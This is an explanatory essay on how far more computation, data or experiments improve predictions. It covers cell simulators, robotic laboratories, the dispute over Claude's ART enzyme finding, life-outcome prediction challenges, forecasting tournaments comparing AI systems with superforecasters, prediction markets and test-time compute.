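Cell simulators fail because nobody fully knows the laws they need to apply, such as which human genes affect which others. The programmer has to guess, and running the program for longer only works out the consequences of the guess.

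A missing measurement can make a simulation useless even when the simulation uses the right law. Suppose the amount of a drug in the blood after t hours is e^(−kt) times the starting amount, and a doctor knows only that k is between 0.1 and 0.3 for a patient. After ten hours, between 5% and 37% of the drug will remain. One blood test could narrow that range, which a faster computer can't do.

Small errors can also build up, as they do in weather forecasts, so a simulator may be good enough for one decision and worthless for one that depends on predictions further ahead.

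Without a check against reality, more computation can make the results more misleading. Suppose a company simulates a million drugs that are all equally good, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top score will be about 49 points too high. With only a thousand drugs, the top score would be about 32 points too high.

If the drugs do differ, some of the apparent advantage is real. When both the real differences and the errors follow a bell curve, the expected real advantage of a drug is

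apparent advantage × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_q is the standard deviation of the drugs' true quality and σ_e that of the errors. If σ_q is 5 and σ_e is 10, a drug that looks 50 points better than average is probably about 10 points better. Laboratory tests of the top twenty would show which of them really are good.

A simulator may also leave out something that the decision depends on. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* asks AI models to find new materials for computer chips and checks their stability with an approximate quantum calculation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of four per run, but only one of its materials had a plausible method of manufacture. Six other models found materials that passed the calculation, but none of those materials had a plausible method of manufacture.

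A database can replace an experiment even when nobody knows the underlying laws, as long as the recorded cases resemble the new one. The same physics folds every protein, and evolution reuses many shapes, so AlphaFold could learn from proteins that were barely related to its target. Cells are less uniform. In the final round of the 2026 challenge, reducing the activity of one gene typically changed the activity of 102 others in a line of brain cancer cells, but only 25 and 32 in the other two lines. The models' predictions were noticeably worse for the brain cancer cells.

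### Automated laboratories

If the records don't contain the answer, someone has to produce new ones. Arc Institute plans more than a billion cell experiments. In the announcement of a 2025 grant, it calls data the biggest barrier to an accurate virtual cell. AI developers have also begun to connect their models to laboratories.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes work with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a robotic laboratory. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals. GPT-5 chose batches of mixtures, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. A separate program rejected any experiment the robots couldn't carry out.

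Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. SynBioBeta, an industry publication, reports that the cost of the protein fell from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422. The same budget therefore buys about 65% more protein for later experiments.

Some of the gain came from information and tools that already existed. Many of GPT-5's mixtures beat the previous best as soon as it had a computer for analysing data and a browser for finding papers. But the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict, and OpenAI says that "biology still requires testing and iteration". The result covers one protein and one production system, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. The result doesn't by itself show how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed, since a conventional search program could also learn a lot from 36,000 tests.

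Other companies were founded to produce experimental data. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a New York company whose laboratory can make and analyse more than 25 alloys a day. Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs are building similar laboratories. In *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (机器之心, 2026), Liam Fedus, a co-founder of Periodic Labs, says AI should go to the laboratory now that it has done so well in mathematics. Unlike a mathematical proof, a claim about a new alloy cannot be checked by computation alone and needs a physical sample.

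Robots make experiments cheaper and can work through the night, but they don't make cells grow faster. They also need maintenance (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system by searching an existing database of DNA sequences. The search used about 950 Claude agents and took 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the search turned up over 200,000 genes for a single type of enzyme, of which the agents chose 20 to examine in more detail. An agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats near one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system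 ART.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". His group had not published its work. But he had used Claude for three years and, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used these drafts to train later models.

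Anthropic denies it in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART.

Both accounts imply that existing data contained the pattern, so finding it was a matter of computation. Mestre says his group analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found on their own.

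The dispute affects estimates of how much computation the search took. If Claude had no access to Mestre's conclusions, 950 agents working for 21 hours reproduced a central part of what a research group had found over several years. If Claude had learned from his drafts, the agents may have needed much less reasoning to recognise the pattern. Mestre has shown that Claude could have received the information, but not that Anthropic trained on it. An independent audit of the training data could settle the question, as could repeating the search with a model trained before he uploaded the drafts.

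Neither possibility establishes what ART does. Anthropic's scientists have begun testing it in the laboratory, and their first results suggest that it may be programmable, as CRISPR is. Finding its function will take more experiments.

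## Life outcomes and hit songs: how little large datasets predict

Biologists can often get a missing measurement by running another experiment on fresh cells, but sociologists can seldom experiment on people's lives, so they usually have to predict from records of past events. Some of these records are very detailed, but the predictions are still poor.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the researchers had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

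In 2017, before the age-15 data became public, the organisers held a competition to predict outcomes in it. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report the results from 160 teams, which had to predict six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

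Each team saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average among the families the teams had seen. The sums cover only families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. Testing on new families matters because there were more variables than families, so a program could easily find a formula that fitted every family it had seen and was useless for any other.

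The best R² scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the squared error by 20% but the typical error by only about 11%, because √0.8 ≈ 0.89. If predicting the average grade for every child typically missed by 0.7 points, the best program would typically miss by about 0.63.

According to *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (2019), the winning entry for those three outcomes combined three kinds of machine-learning model. A regression on four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse than the best entries, and better than many others. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, at age nine.

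The teams used many different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Combining entries therefore helped little. Every team struggled to predict the grades of children who did unusually well or poorly in school.

A forecast with a low R² can still be useful, especially for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction. Suppose a program could divide families into a tenth with a 24% risk of eviction and the rest with a 4% risk. Its R² would be only about 0.06, but a charity that could afford to help a tenth of the families could still use it to choose which ones.

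### Why the predictions failed

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They mostly chose children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best program had predicted. The person leading each interview knew neither the grades nor the prediction.

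Lundberg and colleagues divide the squared error into irreducible error and what they call *learning error*, the extra error from using a predictor worse than the best possible one.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after age nine. Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles did well at an online school until he spent a term studying in the basement, where he played video games. The program had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but his average that term was 1.75.

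Other causes were present earlier but missing from the data. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Lola's grandparents also helped her enrol in a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04.

The survey also recorded some things too crudely. At nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The program treated her like any other child who gave that answer.

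The interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Their evidence is limited because people can usually find a reason for an outcome once they know it, and because 40 interviews can't show how much of the error each cause produced.

Learning error was probably large because there were few families and many variables. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and a program considered only their separate and pairwise effects, it would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 families.

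More computation could reduce only the part of the learning error that comes from using those families' data badly. Data on more families would reduce the rest. More detailed data on each family, such as who helps Lola in the mornings, could reduce the irreducible error. But extra variables also give a program more to learn, so its total error might rise unless the number of families grew too. Neither more computation nor better records at age nine would have revealed that Bella's father would die unexpectedly.

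### Thousands of models

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested how much a wide search for better methods could improve predictions. They used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The search took 959 hours of computing time.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model was no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

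For comparison, the researchers fitted a regression on a single variable that a program picked. The median gain from the full search over this regression was only 0.01. The gain for height was 0.29, but a regression on two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, predicted height as well as the best model did.

These results suggest that trying other standard methods on this dataset would gain very little. They don't rule out better methods, since Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer neural networks that are first trained on many other tables of data.

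### Whole populations

The programs may have needed to learn from more than a few thousand families. Denmark and the Netherlands keep records on all their residents, so researchers can test this.

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, by Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), introduced life2vec, a program that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. They trained it on daily Danish records of health, education, work, income and addresses, and report that it predicted outcomes such as early death much better than earlier methods. This shows that a better method can extract more from such records, but not how close life2vec comes to the best possible prediction.

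A Dutch competition called PreFer tested a similar program against simpler ones. In it, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*). Some used official records on about 4 million people. Others used a survey that included questions about values, relationships and plans but had known outcomes for only 987 people. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) calls the survey data "wide" and the official records "long".

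The organisers used a score called F1. If p is the share of predicted parents who did have a child, and r is the share of actual parents whom the program identified, then

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

The best program using official records had p = 0.55 and r = 0.64, for a score of 0.59. A version of life2vec and a large language model, both adapted to the task, scored 0.57. The best program using the survey had p = 0.91 and r = 0.66, for a score of 0.76.

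Part of the survey's advantage came from having more participants who had children, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey program scored 0.63, too close to 0.59 to show a clear difference. But when they tested both programs on the same people, the survey program had the smaller squared error. Data on 4 million people therefore predicted no better than a survey of about a thousand.

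Sample size mattered up to a point. The program using official records scored only 0.50 with a sample as small as the survey's, but beyond about 100,000 people, more cases hardly helped. The official records mainly lacked information about people's intentions. A simple regression on whether and how soon people planned to have a child scored 0.64. Among people for whom both sources were available, adding predictions from the official records to the best survey program raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68, so each source contained information the other lacked.

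Even complete knowledge of people's plans wouldn't make births fully predictable. Suppose a couple starts trying to conceive at the beginning of the three years and has a 5% chance of succeeding each month. For the child to be born within the three years, they have to conceive in about the first 27 months. The chance that they don't is 0.95²⁷, or about one in four.

Sivak and colleagues simulated this kind of chance, along with miscarriages and failed contraception, to estimate the best possible score. Their estimate for the survey was 0.94 if failed contraception causes 1% of births, and 0.86 if it causes 17%. Both are well above 0.76, so better data or methods might still help. The true limit could be lower, because chance also affects people's jobs and relationships, or higher, because health or genetic data might predict some of what they simulated as chance.

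Better methods have made a larger difference on other questions. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the next recorded event from people's life histories. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, about three times as often as the next-best deep-learning model. This task differs from predicting whether a particular event will happen within several years. The model also did worse for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together.

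Computation can also make old data usable. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that language models, given essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote at age 11, predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. The essays already contained this information, but earlier researchers had no practical way to extract it from thousands of essays.

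### Hit songs in parallel worlds

Some outcomes are hard to predict because people copy each other. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

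All the songs started with no downloads, but different songs became hits in different worlds. A song that got a few early downloads by luck could attract more listeners, who then downloaded it too. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the group without download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

In a second version of the experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity. This made the hits bigger and their success harder to predict.

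The experiment is strong evidence of missing information, because a forecaster who knew only the songs and the general tastes of the audience could not have told the eight worlds apart. Different people visited each world, so a reasoner who knew every visitor's mind and the order in which they arrived might have done better. Differences in the visitors' tastes explain only part of the variation between worlds, though. When the researchers randomly split the participants who saw no download counts into two halves, the songs' market shares differed less between the halves than between the eight worlds.

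### Before and after the first shares

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues looked for a similar limit on Twitter. They tried to predict how often users would share a post, using only information available before anyone had shared it. Their data covered 852 million posts by 51 million users.

The best program reached an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 on posts with complete data. Using only information about the content gave an R² below 0.05. The average number of shares on the sender's earlier posts predicted sharing almost as well as all the other information combined.

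To estimate how well a forecaster could do with far better information, researchers simulated billions of posts spreading through a network of 7 million users. Each user who saw a post had a fixed chance of passing it on. The forecaster knew who had sent the post and exactly how contagious it was, but not who would happen to share it.

When all posts were equally contagious, this forecaster reached an R² of 0.93, because the main difference between posts was who had sent them. When contagiousness varied by just 15%, R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious posts sometimes set off very large cascades, whose sizes are especially hard to predict. Small errors in estimating a post's contagiousness also lowered R² considerably. In one set of simulations, increasing the typical error from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to less than 0.6.

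Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is probably close to what their program achieved. They expect even lower limits where data are scarcer, as with many political and economic events. But their limit depends on treating each decision to share as a random event. A forecaster who knew what each user was about to read and how they felt might predict some of those decisions.

Forecasts become much easier once a post has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) studies this version of the problem, in which the forecaster sees the first k shares and predicts whether there will be many more. A simple model shows how much the early shares can reveal. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener chooses a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely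 to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Before anyone has listened, even a perfect reasoner has an R² of zero. After k listeners have chosen, the best possible R² is

k / (k + 2),

which is 0.5 after two listeners and 0.9 after eighteen.

A record company can use such early results to decide which songs to promote, as film studios do with the results of a film's opening weekend. Martin and colleagues point out that this information comes too late to help decide what to make. A company that can afford to release many songs may therefore do better by testing them on a small audience than by analysing them for longer beforehand.

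## Forecasting tournaments and markets: whether better reasoners see further

A record company can wait for a song's first downloads before deciding whether to promote it. A government usually has to prepare for a possible invasion by a neighbour before any such test is possible, so it relies on forecasts. Psychologists have measured the accuracy of such forecasts since the 1980s, and in 2026 AI systems caught up with some of the best human forecasters. It is less clear whether either group's forecasts are close to the best possible.

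### The Brier score

Tournaments often score forecasts with the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says there is an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

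Now suppose 80% is the best estimate anyone could make from the public evidence. She can then expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. In general, if the best estimate is q, a forecaster who says p expects

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of the irreducible error and a penalty for missing the best estimate, which is often small. If the best estimate is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% expects a score of 0.16, and one who says 70% expects 0.17, which is only 0.01 worse. Luck affects the score on a single question far more than that, so it would take about 250 such questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

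For real events nobody knows q, so a score of 0.16 might come from a perfect forecaster facing hard questions or a poor one facing easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that we can therefore only compare forecasters with each other. A tournament shows who is ahead but not how far the leader is from the limit.

### Superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In a 2005 book he reported that the average expert did little better than guessing and worse than simple statistical rules. Accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

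He and Barbara Mellers then recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They called the top 2% *superforecasters*. Most were not specialists, but they were good with numbers, revised their forecasts often and looked for evidence against their own views. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

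Superforecasters therefore saw five times further ahead than ordinary forecasters. Both groups could read the same public sources, so secret information doesn't explain the gap. But superforecasters worked harder at finding the relevant sources, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of better reasoning.

### The claim that people are near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that computers beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do. Forecasts of world events have a high irreducible error (error that no forecaster can remove), and they think trained people are already close to that limit, especially when they work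 in teams with simple software. They admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor *calibration* (a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time).

A high irreducible error doesn't by itself mean that forecasters are near the limit of accuracy. If the best possible average score were 0.15 and the best teams scored 0.18, most of their error would be irreducible, but a better reasoner could still reduce it by up to 0.03.

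### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers can't be in the training data. Half the questions come from databases of things like share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the answers of several models. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that comparing them with newer AI forecasts requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

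Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to revise their forecasts, even though teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but Tetlock and Mellers's experiments support its point about teams. ForecastBench therefore doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in its strongest form.

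On market questions, the superforecasters and many of the AI systems could also see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) measures how much this helped. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index,

100 × (1 − √Brier),

so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9, so these models would have done better to repeat it. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

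Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question. 442 sets did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the market when tested alone, which is a reasonable test because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is modest evidence that both add something to the market's forecast, but weak evidence about which adds more, partly because the superforecasters' score rests on only 57 questions.

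### Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus makes a fresher comparison. Each season its professional forecasters and the best AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the score. On a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

The bots' average score against the professionals was about −20 in the second quarter of 2025, equivalent to forecasting 54% when the professionals forecast 66%. In spring 2026 it was −1.25, equivalent to 65.2% against 66%. With 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 2026 score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been slightly better.

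*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average score of −0.26 for the bots in the next season, again too small a difference to tell which side was better. These scores compare a team of ten professionals with a team of ten bots. Individually, nine professionals beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

Another Metaculus contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The result shows that an AI can win a live contest against people, but not that AIs are better forecasters in general, because the winner of a contest that size is usually lucky as well as skilled. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons. Its author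 works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he had no commercial reason to play them down.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AIs have matched trained people without clearly beating them. But two seasons of near-equality are not enough to show whether AIs have reached a ceiling or are on their way past people.

If people and AIs remain equally accurate for years, that will be some evidence of a ceiling on accuracy, as the similar predictions of different teams were in the Fragile Families Challenge. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups worked independently, but AIs learn from human writing and can look up other people's forecasts, and human forecasters use AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved their accuracy by 24–28%.

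None of these results shows that AIs forecast further ahead than superforecasters. The events in Metaculus's spring tournament all took place within about five months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that the ForecastBench questions with known answers also skew towards short horizons.

### How much room is left

A 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues, which suggests that forecasts may already be close to the limit of accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for instance by capping what teams can spend on players. The markets' Brier score for sport was 0.04 better than always forecasting 50%, while the professionals' score on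 Metaculus, where many questions concern geopolitics, is 0.13 better.

The same article estimates the limit on forecasting accuracy by analogy with earlier advances. Suppose a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. On the article's three estimates, the best possible AI would give that event an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%. The author admits that he guessed some of the inputs. The highest figure assumes that forecasters fall as far short of the limit as chess champions do. Chess is a poor guide to how much forecasters could improve, because the best move can be worked out from the rules and the position, while public records may lack some of the information needed to predict an election.

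Combining forecasts gives more direct evidence. In the spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, the best bot probably missed something that others found or made mistakes that averaging removed, since all the bots could search the web. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

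### Longer reasoning or fresher news?

Metaculus also ran its own bots with a fixed prompt, which helps to separate the effects of thinking and information. It tested eight models, each in a standard version and one that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight comparisons, so the standard versions could have forecast better with more computation. With GPT-5.1, for example, the average score rose from 4.56 to 11.32 on a scale where zero is the average forecaster. If longer reasoning made no difference, eight wins out of eight would have about a 1 in 256 chance, although this overstates the evidence because every pair answered the same questions.

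The evidence on search is mixed. Metaculus tested one older model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven research set-ups, including one with no research. The best set-up scored 3.47, but the margins of error were so wide that Metaculus couldn't distinguish most of the set-ups. Either news added little, or the model used it badly, or the test was too small to show the benefit.

A test of another system, AIA Forecaster, found a much larger effect. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the system's Brier score in a live test was 3.6 times as high without search. The review gives its score on 64 live market questions as 0.100. If the comparison used those questions, the score without search was about 0.36, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. At least 0.11 of the 0.26 increase would then have come from misplaced confidence rather than missing news. The search may also have found market prices,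 which contain other people's reasoning as well as their information.

### Leaked answers

To avoid waiting for events, developers often *backtest* a system on questions whose answers are already known. They try to hide everything published after the forecast date, but this is difficult. A search engine may give the wrong date for an article, or a page from before the event may have been updated since. The model may also have learned the answer in training, and telling it to ignore that answer doesn't work reliably.

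Even a few leaked answers can distort a backtest. In one backtest, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111. Leaks that brought the AI's score to zero on just 3% of the questions would account for the whole difference. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and a system may read many results for each question. *AI Forecasting in 2026* therefore doesn't accept backtests as proof that AIs match superforecasters, and live tournaments are better evidence.

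### Why markets absorb public information

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and a new public report raises the chance of the event to 60%. Anyone who has understood the report can buy at 40 cents and expect to gain 20. These purchases push the price up to about 60 cents, and after that traders can no longer profit from the report.

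If gathering information costs money, though, prices can't reveal all of it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If the price revealed everything that informed traders knew, anyone could learn it for free by looking at the price. Nobody would then pay for research, so the price couldn't reflect what research would have found.

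In their model, some trading happens for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash, so an onlooker can't be sure that a price rise means good news. Traders buy the information until its advantage only just covers its cost. When some have bought it and others only watch the price, the uncertainty facing the two groups is related by

Var(return | price) = e^(2ac) × Var(return | information),

where c is the cost of the information and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, the people watching the price face about 10.5% more variance than the informed traders do. As the cost falls towards zero, the price comes closer to revealing everything the informed traders know.

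Costly analysis should affect prices the same way costly data does. If a public filing takes $10,000 of work to interpret, the price can't fully reflect what the filing implies. If it did, nobody could recover the $10,000, so nobody would do the work. AI that makes the work cheaper should bring prices closer to what the filing implies and reduce the profit from interpreting it.

### Faster analysis or private data

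Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and a new filing implies a 60% chance of the event. The first trader to work this out can buy 10,000 contracts before the price moves, for an expected gain of $1,000. If five firms have equally fast software, each comes first a fifth of the time and gains $200 on average. A firm would gain up to another $800 per filing from software that always made it first, until its rivals bought the same software.

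Once the price reaches 60 cents, further analysis of the filing earns nothing. But suppose a private survey would change the estimate to 70% or 50%, with equal probability. A trader who had it could buy on the higher estimate or sell on the lower one, and gain 10 cents on average on each of 10,000 contracts, or $1,000 again. The survey keeps its value while its result stays private, although heavy trading may reveal it. If all five firms bought the survey, they would again be racing to trade first. A trader should therefore invest in analysis if rivals are slow, and look for data they don't have if they are just as fast.

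Forecasting companies are trying both more reasoning and more information. Hindustan Times reports that Mantic, a British startup, gives its AI paywalled data. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts. He expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving small investors little chance of a profit.

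One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Someone making fair bets has at most a one in 55,000 chance of doing that, but Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users, so a few could do it by luck if enough of them tried. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, has gained 6% on $100,000 since June, which is also a short record. Neither result shows how much of the profit came from reasoning, data or luck.

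An AI that relies on market prices will have difficulty beating them. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI only matched the market. The AI's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the weather, people can respond to a forecast. Suppose hospitals have a 60% chance of running out of beds this winter if nobody issues a warning. If a health agency publishes a probability p, people take precautions, and the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5p. Publishing 60% would lower the risk to 30% and make the forecast wrong. The agency should publish 40%, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

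In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. It may not exist if the response is abrupt. Suppose the government closes schools whenever the published risk is above 50%, and otherwise does nothing. Closing schools cuts the true risk to 10%, and doing nothing leaves it at 90%, so no published number would be accurate. If the government instead tossed a coin when the forecast was exactly 50%, that forecast would be right, because the two risks average 50%. The coin toss is similar to a mixed strategy in matching pennies, where a player randomizes so that the opponent can't exploit their choice.

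A forecast can also make itself come true. If depositors hear that a bank will almost certainly fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas a forecast that the bank is safe may keep it safe by persuading them to leave their money in. Either forecast could earn an excellent Brier score, so the score wouldn't show whether the forecaster predicted the outcome or caused it.

Once the agency knows how people respond, finding the 40% is a simple calculation. But to learn how they respond, it may have to publish several forecasts and watch what happens.

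Decision-makers often need to forecast what will happen if they take a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a city tends to hire more police when it expects crime to rise. A forecaster may correctly predict more crime if the city hires more police, even though the hiring would reduce crime. To measure the effect of extra police, the city could send them to randomly chosen districts and compare those with the rest.

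## Language models given more time to think: which tasks gain

Human forecasters and AI systems usually look up news while they think, so it is hard to tell how much the thinking itself contributes. A language model without internet access allows a cleaner test, because its training fixes the information it has and researchers can vary how much it computes before it answers.

*Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each one. If it has to give the product of 47 and 86 immediately, it must do all the work before it writes the first digit. If it first writes that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, it does more calculation and then only has to add two numbers. The working it writes before the answer is called a *chain of thought*,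 and developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones.

A user can also use more computation by asking the same question many times. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The user still needs a way to identify a correct attempt. A simple program can check sudoku solutions against the rules, and it can run code on test cases, though these may miss some errors.

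Without a checker, the usual way to choose among a model's attempts is a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly win after enough attempts. But if it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time, extra attempts make that wrong answer more likely to win.

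### Mathematics and logic

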